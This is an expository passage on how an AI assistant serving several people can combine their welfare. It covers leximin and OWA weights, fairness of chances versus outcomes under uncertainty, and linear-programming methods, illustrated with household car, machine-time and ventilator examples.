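With steps of 1, a range of 100 and a last weight of 1, the second-to-last weight must exceed 100, and the one before that must exceed 100 × 101, or 10,100. This lower bound grows by a factor of 101 with each earlier weight. For ten people, the first weight must exceed 100 × 101^8, so the last weight is at most about 10^−18 of the first.

Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. If the worst-off person has a utility of 40, the weighted sum exceeds 4 × 10^19, and at that size the numbers a computer can store are 8,192 apart. The best-off person's utility adds at most 100, so it is lost in rounding. Solving for leximin in rounds, one position at a time, avoids such weights. If utilities can differ by any amount, however small, no finite weights are steep enough to match leximin in every case.

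In the single-parameter Gini family, the condition becomes

θ > ln(1 + M/s) / ln(n/(n − 1)).

On the same scale, θ must exceed about 11.4 for three people, 44 for ten and 4,600 for a thousand. These values work for every possible pair of vectors. For the household's four plans, a θ of only 5.7 is enough to give leximin's choice, because the differences between the plans are much larger than in the worst case.

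### Asking for the weights

The most direct way to set the weights is to ask people how many points for one beneficiary are worth one point for someone worse off. Two answers are enough for three beneficiaries. If one point for the worst-off is worth 1⅔ points for the middle person, and one point for the middle person is worth 1½ points for the best-off, the weights are in the ratio 5 : 3 : 2, which gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

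But people rarely have answers this precise. Someone who said 1.6 instead of 1⅔ would get A instead of B, and Ana would drop from 40 to 10. A designer can reduce this risk by showing people the plans that follow from their answers and letting them revise those answers.

People's answers about two beneficiaries may also not carry over to a larger group. In *Giving to Varying Numbers of Others*, Robson and Bone (2018) ran a laboratory experiment in which each participant divided real money between themselves and a varying number of other people. On average, participants gave away more in total as the group grew. Their choices mix self-interest with views about how to treat others, but the result still suggests asking about groups of the size the system will serve.

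### Learning weights from past decisions

Past choices also limit the weights. If the household chose B when A and C were available, then 30w₁ must exceed 45w₂ + 5w₃, and 28w₃ must exceed 15w₂. Each further comparison adds another inequality and narrows the range of possible weights. No member of the single-parameter Gini family satisfies both inequalities, so a program that searched only that family would have to treat the household's choice as a mistake.

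In *Learning Social Welfare Functions*, Pardeshi, Procaccia and colleagues (2024) worked out how much data is needed to learn a decision maker's welfare function when it is a power mean with a separate weight for each person. Each data point is a pair of utility vectors and the decision maker's preference between them.

The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of beneficiaries if the individual weights are known, and with the number of beneficiaries times that logarithm if the program must learn them too. Going from ten people to a thousand multiplies the first requirement by about 3 and the second by about 300. Mistakes in the recorded preferences raise the bound on each, by a factor of about 1.6 if each preference has a 10% chance of being wrong and by a factor of 25 if the chance is 40%.

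An OWA is in one respect easier to learn than a power mean, because each comparison gives a linear inequality in the weights, so standard results on linear classifiers apply. The number of comparisons needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of positions.

Pardeshi and colleagues note that the individual weights stop affecting the result at the maximin end of the power means. The weights of a decision maker who always followed maximin therefore couldn't be inferred from any amount of data.

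The harder problem is whether the past decisions deserve imitation. One of the paper's examples is the record of US health officials' decisions to close and reopen schools, restaurants and gyms during the Covid-19 pandemic. Learning a welfare function from that record assumes that the officials acted in the public interest and came close to maximising one. If they sometimes gave in to pressure from one industry, the fitted weights would favour its members, and a system using those weights would continue to do so. The method also takes everyone's utilities as given, so any error in putting them on one scale carries over into the weights.

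### A short list of policies

Decision makers may find it easier to choose between a few concrete policies than between weights. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) compute a small set of policies, called a *portfolio*. For every power mean between maximin and the sum rule, the portfolio contains a policy that reaches at least a chosen fraction α of the best attainable welfare.

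Their algorithm starts at a setting so close to maximin that the best policy there also does well at every setting closer to maximin. It then moves towards the sum rule for as long as it can guarantee that this policy stays above α. When it no longer can, it adds the best policy for the new setting and continues. The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest possible reward. This bound doesn't depend on the number of beneficiaries.

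In practice the portfolios were small. One test used data from ARMMAN, an Indian organisation that sends health information to mothers by automated calls and can have health workers phone only some of them each week. A single policy reached at least 92% of the best welfare at every setting, and two policies reached 98%, compared with 55% for two policies picked at random. In a simulation of disaster relief for 12 clusters of neighbourhoods, one policy reached 71% and four reached 99.8%. In a simulation of a taxi with four routes, three policies reached 97% but eight reached only 87%, which Kim and colleagues attribute to randomness in training and the difficulty of finding optimal policies.

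The search can take a lot of computation. Finding the seven-policy portfolio for the health calls required solving 69 optimisation problems, although another method found seven policies that reached 99% by solving only seven problems.

The same idea works for an OWA. In the household, at least one of A and C is within 5% of the best value at every setting of the single-parameter Gini family, so the assistant could offer just those two. But plans that differ little in overall welfare can differ greatly for one person. Under equal weights, B scores 90% as high as A, yet Ana has four times as much under B as under A. The percentages also depend on where zero lies. If everyone's utilities rose by 100, all four plans' scores would be nearly equal in percentage terms.

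### Weights that vary with the stakes

Fixed weights give the worst-off the same priority in all conditions, but hospitals often change their priorities in an emergency. In normal conditions, they often treat the sickest patients first. Under New York State's 2015 guidelines for an influenza pandemic, hospitals would instead give ventilators to the patients whom treatment would be most likely to save.

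Echenique, Mekonnen and Yenmez (2026), in *Endogenous Inequality Aversion*, looked for a welfare rule that makes this shift automatically. Switching at a simple threshold can lead to a contradiction. Suppose two patients have survival chances of 30% and 60%, and the only ventilator would multiply the chance of whoever receives it by 1.5. The hospital uses average survival in a crisis and maximin otherwise, and it defines a crisis as welfare below 0.5.

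- If it assumes a crisis, the stronger patient gets the ventilator. The chances become 30% and 90%, the average is 0.6, and there is no crisis.
- If it assumes normal conditions, the weaker patient gets it. The chances become 45% and 60%, the minimum is 0.45, and there is a crisis.

Echenique and colleagues avoid the contradiction by letting the level of welfare set the weights and requiring that the weights produce that same level. In a simple version, utilities run from 0 to 1 and welfare v satisfies

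v = (1 − v) × average + v × minimum,

which gives v = average / (1 + average − minimum). With the household's utilities divided by 100, B wins with 0.493, ahead of C with 0.474. If a crisis cuts every utility to a tenth, A wins with 0.062, ahead of B with 0.057. An OWA with fixed weights would make the same choice before and after the cut.

Their main application is a hospital with many patients. The planner favours the stronger patients when ventilators are scarce and the more vulnerable ones when there are nearly enough for everybody. This alone is weak evidence that weights need to vary, because a fixed mix of average and minimum makes the same switch. When there are too few ventilators for all the vulnerable patients, somebody is left with the lowest survival chance under either policy, so the minimum is the same and the choice depends on the average. Under leximin, the planner would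 still treat the vulnerable patients, since that leaves fewer people with the lowest chance.

The direction of the shift is a moral choice. The paper also characterises the opposite rule, under which the worst-off gain priority as welfare falls. Its example is governments that responded to crises by moving education money towards vulnerable students. Both rules need a scale with a meaningful zero and unit, which an OWA with fixed weights does not require.

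### What people choose in experiments

Surveys can show whether the people a system serves would find its choices acceptable, though they can't prove that a set of weights is right. In *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020) asked US participants to choose one drink for two hotel guests. Each participant saw 20 tables, each listing four drinks with scores for how much the two guests would enjoy them. The researchers worked out which of four rules best matched each person's choices: maximin, the sum rule, picking the drink with the highest single score, or making the guests' enjoyment as equal as possible.

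| Who chooses the drink | Participants | Best matched by maximin | Best matched by the sum rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The participant, as hotel manager | 36 | 83% | 3% |
| A robot manager | 35 | 63% | 17% |
| A robot, for two friends | 35 | 83% | 9% |
| A robot, for two strangers | 34 | 71% | 6% |
| A manager, for the participant and another guest | 33 | 48% | 18% |

In the last condition, participants didn't know which of the two guests they were. The groups were small, and Gates and colleagues found no significant difference between the conditions overall.

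These percentages are weaker evidence for maximin than they seem. In one table, one drink gave the two guests 5 and 8 points, and another gave them 4 and 11. Maximin favours the first drink, but so does any OWA that gives the less satisfied guest more than three times the weight of the other. With two guests, a steep OWA and maximin usually agree, and the study did not offer an OWA as a possible explanation.

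Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the Nash product, which lies between the sum rule and maximin. Participants saw three health proposals that affected three equally large groups and picked the best compromise. In one scenario, a proposal cut the cost of a medical visit by $1 for one group and $101 for each of the others, while another cut it by $51 for everyone. The first scores higher under the sum rule, the second scores higher under the Nash product, and both score 51 under the OWA weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

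When the sum rule and the Nash product disagreed, participants who saw only the numbers picked the Nash product's proposal in 116 of 216 answers (54%) and the sum rule's in 37 (17%). Random guessing would pick each about a third of the time. Participants who also saw a chart in which area represented the total picked the Nash product's proposal in 165 of 216 answers (76%), even though the chart was designed to make the sum rule's choice stand out.

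Moore and colleagues also compared the Nash product with maximin and with a rule that subtracts a penalty for the gaps between groups. Participants preferred the Nash product's proposal to maximin's. They also preferred it to the penalty rule's proposal at every penalty strength where the two rules chose different proposals. For groups of equal size, the penalty rule is an OWA with evenly spaced weights, and at two strengths it chose the same proposals as the Nash product in every scenario. So the results count against very flat and very steep weights, but we can't use them to choose between the Nash product and a well-chosen OWA. Most participants in the questionnaire study by Cowell and colleagues also rejected both extremes.

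Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, the idea of choosing without knowing one's own position, has also been tested with an AI assistant. In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023) recruited 2,508 people for five online studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees from fields of unequal density. The other three members were bots, though most participants believed they were human. The participant chose whether an AI assistant should help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those with the best fields. Some participants chose before learning which field they had, and others chose afterwards.

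In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). In two larger studies, with about 890 recruits each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. There was no significant effect in the last study, which replaced the descriptions of the two principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", so the result depends partly on wording.

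Choices to help the disadvantaged were also fairly stable. In the second study, the researchers later assigned some participants a new field where the other principle would pay them more. Among participants who had chosen to help the disadvantaged, 66% of those who chose behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position.

The veil seems to have opposite effects in the two experiments, since it raised support for the worst-off in the harvesting game but went with less use of maximin in the drinks task. This is probably because the comparison groups differed. In the harvesting game, people who knew their position had money at stake, and the veil removed their reason to favour themselves. In the drinks task, participants who weren't behind the veil were choosing for strangers and had nothing to gain. Those behind it could be recipients themselves, and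 some treated the choice as a gamble, making comments such as "one of us might as well be very happy". A designer who wants impartial judgements about weights may therefore do better to ask people who aren't beneficiaries, and to keep the veil for those who are.

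## Fair chances or fair outcomes when results are uncertain

So far, each plan has given every household member a known utility, but an assistant often knows only the probabilities of different outcomes. A job may fail on the cluster, a borrowed car may not arrive, or the assistant may toss a coin to settle a conflict. The designer then has to average over the possible outcomes as well as combine people's utilities, and the order of these steps can change which plan is chosen.

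*Welfare of expected utilities* averages each person's utility over chance and then applies the rule across people, an order economists call *ex ante*. *Expected welfare* uses the *ex post* order, applying the rule across people in each possible outcome and then averaging the results over chance. Adler points out in *Inequality and uncertainty* that the problem of choosing between the two arises for any policymaker who gives some weight to equality.

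### The coin and the split day

Suppose Ana and Ben both want the car on Saturday. Having it all day is worth 1 to each, and not having it is worth 0. Option X gives the car to Ana, and option Y gives it to Ben. Under option Z they split the day and lose some of it to the handover, so each gets 0.4 for certain. They can also toss a fair coin to choose between X and Y.

| Option | Possible outcomes | Expected utilities | Lowest expected utility | Average of the lowest utility |
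|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Coin | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Z | (0.4, 0.4) | (0.4, 0.4) | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Maximin picks the coin if the designer averages over chance first, and Z if the designer averages last. An OWA's choice can also depend on this order. If the better-off person's weight is v, both X and Y score v, so the coin's expected welfare is v. Z's is 0.4, so Z wins if v is below 0.4. Under welfare of expected utilities, where averaging comes first, the coin scores 0.5 whatever the weights are, so it beats Z.

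The sum rule gives the same result whether we take expectations before or after adding people's utilities, because the expected total equals the total of the expected utilities. For an OWA whose weights fall from the worst-off person to the best-off, expected welfare can be lower than the welfare of expected utilities but never higher. The two are equal if everyone keeps the same rank in every outcome, since each person then keeps the same weight.

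Leximin ranks outcomes without giving them scores, so there are no scores to average when results are uncertain. In *Assessing risky social situations*, Fleurbaey (2009) instead averages the lowest utility in each outcome, then the second lowest, and so on, and compares the resulting lists by leximin. The coin gives the list (0, 1) and Z gives (0.4, 0.4), so Z ranks higher.

### Harsanyi's theorem

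In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), Harsanyi gave an argument for the sum rule that relies on chance. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, restate it for *prospects*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. It has two premises:

1. **Expected utility.** The planner's ranking of prospects and each person's ranking both follow expected utility. This requires *mixture independence*: if one prospect is better than another, replacing the same share of each with a chance of some third prospect does not change which is better.
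2. **Ex-ante Pareto.** This is the earlier Pareto condition applied to prospects. In particular, if everyone is indifferent between two prospects, they are equally good overall.

The conclusion is that the planner must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. The proof is short for two people. Let V(a, b) be the value that the planner gives to an outcome with Ana at a and Ben at b, and set V(0, 0) to 0. Now compare two coin tosses:

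- Heads gives (a, b) and tails gives (0, 0).
- Heads gives (a, 0) and tails gives (0, b).

Suppose one fair coin toss gives Ana a and Ben b on heads, and gives both of them 0 on tails. A second toss gives Ana a and Ben 0 on heads, and Ana 0 and Ben b on tails. Ana has an even chance of a or 0 in both tosses, and Ben has an even chance of b or 0, so each of them is indifferent between the two. By ex-ante Pareto, the tosses are equally good, so their expected values must match. If V(0, 0) = 0, then V(a, b) = V(a, 0) + V(0, b). The planner therefore can't care whether good luck comes to both people together or to only one of them.

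Ana is also indifferent between a utility of a for certain and a chance a of getting 1. With Ben at 0 either way, V(a, 0) must equal a × V(1, 0). The same holds for Ben, so

V(a, b) = a × V(1, 0) + b × V(0, 1).

This is a weighted sum, and anonymity makes the two weights equal. *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* (2018) adds that the weights are guaranteed to be positive only under the strong form of Pareto used here, and that they may not be unique. For example, if Ana and Ben always had the same utility, only the sum of their weights would matter.

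Leximin and an OWA with falling weights are not weighted sums in this sense, so each must violate a premise. Maximin, when it maximizes the expected value of the lowest welfare, violates ex-ante Pareto because it picks Z even though Ana and Ben each expect 0.5 from the coin and only 0.4 from Z.

Ranking options by the welfare of expected utilities violates mixture independence. Let Y⁻ be a slightly worse version of Y that gives (0, 0.9). Leximin ranks X above Y⁻, because the lowest utilities tie at 0 and 1 is higher than 0.9. Mixing each option half and half with X leaves X unchanged at (1, 0) but turns Y⁻ into a lottery with expected utilities of (0.5, 0.45). Leximin ranks this lottery above X, which reverses the order. An OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 reverses it too.

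| Method | Mixture independence | Ex-ante Pareto | Priority to the worse-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum rule | Yes | Yes | No |
| Welfare of expected utilities, leximin or OWA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Expected welfare, leximin or OWA | Yes | No | Yes |

The theorem applies only to utilities that reflect people's attitudes to gambles. A score of 0.4 for Z has to mean that Ana is indifferent between half the day and a 40% chance of the whole day. If the numbers are hours with the car, she may well prefer the certain 0.4 to the coin. If Ben does too, there is no unanimous preference for the coin that a rule could override. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk also report what the philosopher John Broome calls the standard objection, that numbers derived from gambles may not measure well-being at all.

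*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, a forum post about AI systems that combine everyone's preferences, uses the theorem to argue that a system with a separate concern for equality could make a choice that everyone opposes. According to the post, people's aversion to risk already accounts for what is good about equality.

### The case for fair chances

Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, replied to Harsanyi with a simpler choice. Suppose the day can't be split, so the assistant must either give the car to Ana or toss the coin. The sum rule ranks these two options equally. Diamond thought the coin was better because it gives Ben a fair chance. Welfare of expected utilities also ranks the coin higher, since (0.5, 0.5) ranks above (1, 0). Expected welfare with an anonymous rule ranks the two options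 equally, because one person gets 1 and the other 0 in every case.

A commenter on the forum post reaches a similar view through a bargaining example. One party wants the universe turned into paperclips and another wants staples, and each has a 30% chance of winning if they fight. A system that chose paperclips would leave the staple side worse off than fighting, but a 50–50 lottery would leave both sides better off in expectation. An expected-utility maximiser can't rank that lottery above both of its possible results. Someone else suggested tossing a coin to decide which maximiser to build. The commenter replied that that system would not itself reflect the two sides' preference for a fair lottery.

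Fair chances create a problem after the coin lands. If Ana wins, the expected utilities become (1, 0), and a second toss would bring them back to (0.5, 0.5). An assistant that recalculated after each toss would never stop tossing. The economists Larry Epstein and Uzi Segal avoid this by letting the decision depend on the past, so that one fair toss is enough, but the assistant then has to keep a record of earlier tosses.

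The more serious complaint is that somebody still ends up with nothing. With Z available, applying leximin to expected utilities favours the coin, yet leximin ranks the outcome (0.4, 0.4) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1). The assistant would be choosing an option certain to turn out worse by its own standard. Fleurbaey gives the example of a change in the climate with two possible scenarios. In one, the extreme latitudes gain and the low latitudes suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. Both leave a much worse distribution than no change would. But if nobody's expected utility falls, a planner who looks only at expected utilities must call the change harmless.

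This is a good reason to reject the coin when Z is available, but it doesn't answer Diamond, whose case has no Z. Broome thinks the value of a fair chance belongs in the utilities. Suppose Ben is at 0.1 if he loses a fair toss, and at 0 if the assistant gives Ana the car without one. The expected lowest utility is then 0.1 for the coin, 0 for X and 0.4 for Z, so expected welfare ranks the coin above X, as Diamond wanted, and still ranks Z first. The designer has to estimate how much a fair chance is worth to the person who loses, which is difficult, but this makes the assumption explicit.

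### The case for fair outcomes

Anyone who favours Z must explain why two people's shared preference for the coin should not decide the choice. Fleurbaey answers that they share it only because neither knows how the coin will land. If they knew, one would want the coin and the other would want Z. The assistant doesn't know who would win the toss, but it knows that the toss would leave one person at 1 and the other at 0, and nothing else is relevant to an impartial choice. Picking Z gives priority to the informed preference of the person who would lose the toss.

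This argument does not apply when people share the same luck. Suppose there is a one-half probability that a neighbour will lend Ana and Ben a car each, and they must give up Z to wait for the answer. Either both will have welfare 1 or both will have welfare 0. Each has an expected welfare of 0.5, no inequality can arise, and they would still agree after learning the answer. Fleurbaey holds that a planner should follow their preference in this case.

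Some rules that favour the worse-off fail this test. The sum of square roots averages 1.00 for waiting and is 1.26 for Z, so it selects Z even though both people prefer waiting. The power mean with q = ½ ranks known outcomes in the same order, but it scores waiting at 0.5 and Z at 0.4. It passes the test because it gives a score of x whenever everyone is at x. Economists call such a score the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level that would be just as good if everybody had it. An OWA with weights that add up to 1 has the same property.

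Fleurbaey proves that a continuous rule must rank prospects by the expected value of this score if it meets three conditions:

- A prospect that is better in every possible outcome is better overall (*dominance*).
- The planner respects unanimous preferences when everyone faces the same risk.
- The planner respects unanimous preferences when there is no risk.

He then extends the respect for people's preferences to all prospects in which nobody's rank changes, however unequal they are. Combined with dominance, anonymity and continuity, this requirement leaves only expected welfare under an OWA with positive weights. Replacing continuity with a version of Hammond equity gives leximin applied to the average welfare at each rank. This is a substantial argument for an OWA over a power mean for a designer who has settled on expected welfare.

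Private gambles still pose a problem. Suppose Ana and Ben are both at 50 on the household's scale, and compare three prospects that depend on a fair coin.

| Prospect | Heads | Tails | Expected utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| No risk | (50, 50) | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| Ana gambles | (92, 50) | (10, 50) | (51, 50) |
| Shared risk | (70, 70) | (28, 28) | (49, 49) |

Ana's gamble raises her expected utility and does not affect Ben, so it seems better than no risk. Both people prefer no risk to the shared risk, so Ana's gamble should also be better than the shared risk. But an OWA with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 scores the shared risk higher whichever way the coin lands, by 70 to 62.6 or by 28 to 22. Dominance therefore requires ranking the shared risk above Ana's gamble.

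The conflict doesn't depend on those weights. Fleurbaey shows that a planner must use a weighted sum if they accept dominance and always let a group take an equal risk that its members want when nobody else faces any risk. This result is stronger than Harsanyi's theorem because it assumes much less about the planner's rationality and applies the Pareto principle to fewer cases.

Under the same OWA, expected welfare is 42.3 if Ana gambles and 50 if she doesn't, so an assistant using it would stop her. If Ben were at 5 or at 95, the gamble could not change which of them was worse off, and the assistant would let her go ahead. Ben's level therefore affects whether Ana may gamble, which is the OWA's failure of separability again. Fleurbaey notes that the fixed well-being of people who have already died could also affect which risks the living may take. A household assistant can avoid the worst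 of this by letting people decide for themselves whether to take purely private risks.

### Mixing the two

A planner could also give some weight to both chances and outcomes:

value = λ × (welfare of expected utilities) + (1 − λ) × (expected welfare).

With maximin and λ at 0.5, giving Ana the car outright (X) scores 0, the coin scores 0.25 and splitting the day (Z) scores 0.4. Many people would probably rank the three the same way.

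In *On the Measurement of Inequality under Uncertainty* (1997), Ben-Porath, Gilboa and the economist David Schmeidler proposed a family of rules that includes such averages. An OWA with falling weights takes the lowest of several weighted averages over people. Their rules take the lowest of several weighted averages over all combinations of a person and an outcome, so they can respond to unequal chances and unequal results together. *Unequal Uncertainties and Uncertain Inequalities* goes further, deriving from a few axioms that welfare should lie strictly between the two pure evaluations.

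Fleurbaey objects that a mixture combines the drawbacks of both methods. In the car example, with λ at 0.5, the mixture picks Z even though Ana and Ben both prefer the coin. If a slower handover cut Z to (0.2, 0.2), the mixture would pick the coin, by 0.25 to 0.2, even though maximin ranks Z above either result of the toss. A designer who finds both Diamond's case and the complaint about outcomes convincing may accept these drawbacks. Broome's approach gives the same ranking of X, the coin and Z without violating dominance.

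### The dispute in machine learning

Researchers who train systems to serve several users disagree about the same two objectives. In *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) maximise expected welfare, which they measure with the geometric mean (for two users, the square root of the Nash product). They compare a coin flip between (1, 0) and (0, 1) with a policy that gives both users slightly less than 0.5 every time. The geometric mean of the coin flip's expected utilities is 0.5, so the coin flip looks slightly better by that measure. But in every *episode* (one run of the task from start to finish), one user gets 0 and the geometric mean is 0, so the coin flip's expected welfare is also 0. Fan and colleagues don't want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every episode and fair only on average.

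*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected welfare can't guarantee fair treatment because the welfare function is nonlinear. It instead maximises the generalized Gini welfare of expected returns, where a return is a user's total reward over an episode. Nonlinearity explains why the two objectives differ, but it doesn't show which one is fair.

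A better argument for the 2026 paper's objective comes from repeated episodes. Suppose one policy gives (1, 0.4) in every episode, and another tosses a coin each time between (1, 0.4) and (0.4, 1). An anonymous rule gives all these episodes the same score, so the two policies have equal expected welfare. After a thousand episodes, the first policy has given one user 1,000 and the other 400, while the second has given each about 700. Welfare of expected returns is higher under the second policy because the first gives the same user less every time. Expected welfare does not reflect this when each episode is scored separately.

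Fan and colleagues' objective can reflect this too if an episode is long enough to include the repetitions. Their example is an assistant that buys desserts for a household and should consider who got their favourite in previous weeks. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much time a single "outcome" covers. Welfare of expected returns also has the advantage of being much easier to maximise computationally in small environments.

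Heitzig and Potham's 2026 objective for increasing human power uses a third order of aggregation. It combines people's power at each moment, then combines the moments, and averages over chance last. If Ana had one bit of power and Ben three, swapping their positions every month would score no better than leaving them as they were. That makes sense for losses that later gains can't repair, but not for things people can share by taking turns, such as a car. The objective also includes an aversion to uncertainty, so it can reject a risk that everyone shares equally, even if the risk raises everyone's expected power. Fleurbaey's condition on equal risks would forbid this for utilities.

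### Repeated decisions and irreversible ones

The results of the two methods get closer as the choice is repeated. Suppose Ana and Ben toss a coin for the car every Saturday, and each cares only about their own total over the whole period. The table shows the expected average per Saturday for whichever of them turns out less lucky.

| Number of Saturdays | Coin every week | Z every week |
|---|---|---|
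| 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 52 | 0.44 | 0.40 |

From 16 Saturdays on, the coin narrowly beats Z even under expected welfare with maximin. Taking turns does better still, because after any even number of Saturdays each person's average is exactly 0.5. Welfare of expected utilities is therefore a reasonable shortcut for many small decisions about the same people.

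The shortcut fails if the luck doesn't even out. A cluster scheduler might break ties using a random order drawn at installation and kept for years. Each laboratory had a fair chance in the draw, but one of them goes last in every tie. The shortcut also fails if a single loss is too large for later wins to offset, as when Ben needs the car to get to his sister's wedding.

Expected welfare suits a single irreversible decision better, especially if a safe option guarantees everyone something acceptable. A designer who uses it must check that the utilities describe final results. In the ventilator example, patients' scores were their chances of survival, which are already averages over possible results. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug. The full dose will save one of two patients, while splitting it gives each an independent 40% chance of survival. The split looks like Z, but both patients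 survive 16% of the time, only one survives 48% of the time and neither survives 36% of the time. With survival worth 1 and death 0, the split's expected lowest utility is 0.16, although each patient's expected utility is 0.4.

Expected welfare under maximin is still higher for the split, even though the split saves 0.8 lives on average instead of 1, because the whole dose always leaves one patient at 0. Under an OWA, the whole dose has higher expected welfare if the better-off patient's weight is above about 0.31. If the hospital gives the whole dose to one patient and their claims are equal, expected welfare is the same whoever receives it, so a coin toss gives both a fair chance without lowering expected welfare.

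## Computing the best action

Once the designer has chosen a rule, its weights and a way to treat chance, a program can look for the best action. If the list of actions is short, the program can sort each action's utilities and compare all the actions, as in the household tables. Sorting a thousand utilities takes a computer a fraction of a millisecond, so a scheduler with a thousand accounts can check tens of thousands of schedules within seconds.

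Tiny arithmetic errors can change leximin's choice, because even the smallest difference in the lowest utility is decisive. Computers store 0.1 + 0.2 as slightly more than 0.3, so if one schedule gives Ana blocks of 0.1 and 0.2 hours and another gives her a single block of 0.3, leximin may pick the first even if it is worse for everyone else. Rounding all utilities to a sensible step, such as a minute, prevents this. Ignoring differences below some tolerance is riskier because it can produce cycles. With a tolerance of 1, (10, 30) beats (10.8, 20), which beats (11.6, 12), which beats (10, 30).

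Checking every action becomes impossible when actions are combinations of many smaller choices. There are about 12 billion billion ways to assign 40 jobs to three machines. If the assistant can divide something continuous, such as time, there are infinitely many actions.

### Dividing machine time

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chi share 12 hours on a machine. An hour is worth 1 to Ana, 1 to Ben and 2 to Chi, and Ana has only two hours of work, so her utility can't exceed 2. The sum rule gives Chi all 12 hours, for utilities of (0, 0, 24). Leximin gives Ana her two hours and divides the other ten so that Ben and Chi have equal utility, for utilities of (2, 6.67, 6.67).

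An OWA can agree with either rule, depending on its weights.

| Hours for Ana, Ben, Chi | Utilities | Value with 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Value with 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 12 | 0, 0, 24 | 2.40 | 6.00 |
| 2, 2, 8 | 2, 2, 16 | 3.40 | 5.50 |
| 2, 6.67, 3.33 | 2, 6.67, 6.67 | 3.87 | 4.80 |

With strictly falling weights, one of these three allocations is always best, so the choice jumps from one to another as the weights change. Once Ana and Ben have two hours each, another hour for Ben beats an hour for Chi only if the middle weight is more than twice the last one. Weights of 0.51, 0.32 and 0.17 don't quite meet that condition, so Ben gets 2 hours. Weights of 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15 do, so he gets 6.67. Changing each weight by at most 0.02 therefore moves 4.67 hours from Chi to Ben.

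An error in the utilities can have the same effect. If Chi gained 2.3 per hour instead of 2, the weights 0.52, 0.33 and 0.15 would also leave Ben with 2 hours. Under a power mean, the split between Ben and Chi instead shifts gradually as the exponent changes. A designer who uses an OWA should therefore try slightly different weights before relying on the answer.

### The linear program for an OWA

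The machine-time problem is almost a *linear program*, a problem whose objective and limits are all sums of variables multiplied by constants. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of variables. The only obstacle is that computing the OWA requires sorting the people by welfare. The OWA is linear within any one ranking of the people, but ten people have 3.6 million possible rankings.

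Ogryczak and Śliwiński (2003), in *On solving linear programs with the ordered weighted averaging objective*, remove the sorting. They start from Tₖ, the total utility of the k worst-off people. Pick any level t, and call the amount by which a person is below t that person's shortfall. Then

Tₖ = the maximum over t of (k × t − the sum of all shortfalls below t).

The household's plan B gives utilities of 40, 45 and 90. The two worst-off members have a total of 85, which matches the result of the formula.

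| t | 2 × t | Shortfalls of Ana, Ben, Chi | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 0, 0, 0 | 80 |
| 45 | 90 | 5, 0, 0 | 85 |
| 60 | 120 | 20, 15, 0 | 85 |
| 90 | 180 | 50, 45, 0 | 85 |
| 100 | 200 | 60, 55, 10 | 75 |

Raising t by one point adds 2 to the result and subtracts 1 for each person below t. So the result rises while fewer than two people are below t, stays the same while exactly two are, and falls once all three are.

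An OWA is a weighted sum of these totals, with coefficients wₖ − wₖ₊₁ (and wₙ₊₁ set to 0). Putting the formula in place of each total gives the following program:

maximise Σₖ (wₖ − wₖ₊₁) × (k × tₖ − Σᵢ dᵢₖ)

subject to dᵢₖ ≥ tₖ − uᵢ and dᵢₖ ≥ 0 for every person i and position k.

The program also includes the usual limits, such as the 12 hours. The solver chooses the hours, the levels t and the shortfalls d together. The constraints allow d to exceed the true shortfall, but with falling weights every coefficient is positive, so overstating a shortfall only lowers the objective. For the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the coefficients are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The totals at the best allocation are 2, 8.67 and 15.33, so the value is 3.87, as in the table.

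The program has one shortfall for each pair of a person and a position, so there are 9 for the household and a million for a thousand accounts. Ogryczak and Śliwiński recommended solving the program directly for up to a few dozen beneficiaries. If two neighbouring weights are equal, the coefficient on the corresponding total is zero, and the designer can make the program smaller by dropping that total. An objective that counts only the worst-off tenth and the overall total needs just one level t and one shortfall per person.

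They also give a second program, which uses the OWA's other form, the lowest average over all assignments of its weights to people. This program has one constraint for each assignment, but a solver can add them as needed. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the machine-time example goes as follows:

1. Start with 0.6 for Ana, 0.3 for Ben and 0.1 for Chi. The best allocation gives Ana 2 hours and Ben 10, and the average is 4.2. But Chi is now the worst-off.
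2. Add the assignment that fits this new order, with 0.6 for Chi, 0.3 for Ana and 0.1 for Ben, and maximise the lower of the two averages. Ben gets 7.83, Chi gets 4.33 and the lower average is 3.98. Ana is now the worst-off, followed by Chi.
3. Add 0.6 for Ana, 0.3 for Chi and 0.1 for Ben. Ben and Chi both get 6.67, and the lowest average is 3.87. This equals the allocation's true OWA value, so the search is over.

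Three of the six assignments were enough. Each round's answer is also an upper limit on the best possible value, so a designer who stops early knows the most they could still gain.

### Weights that rise

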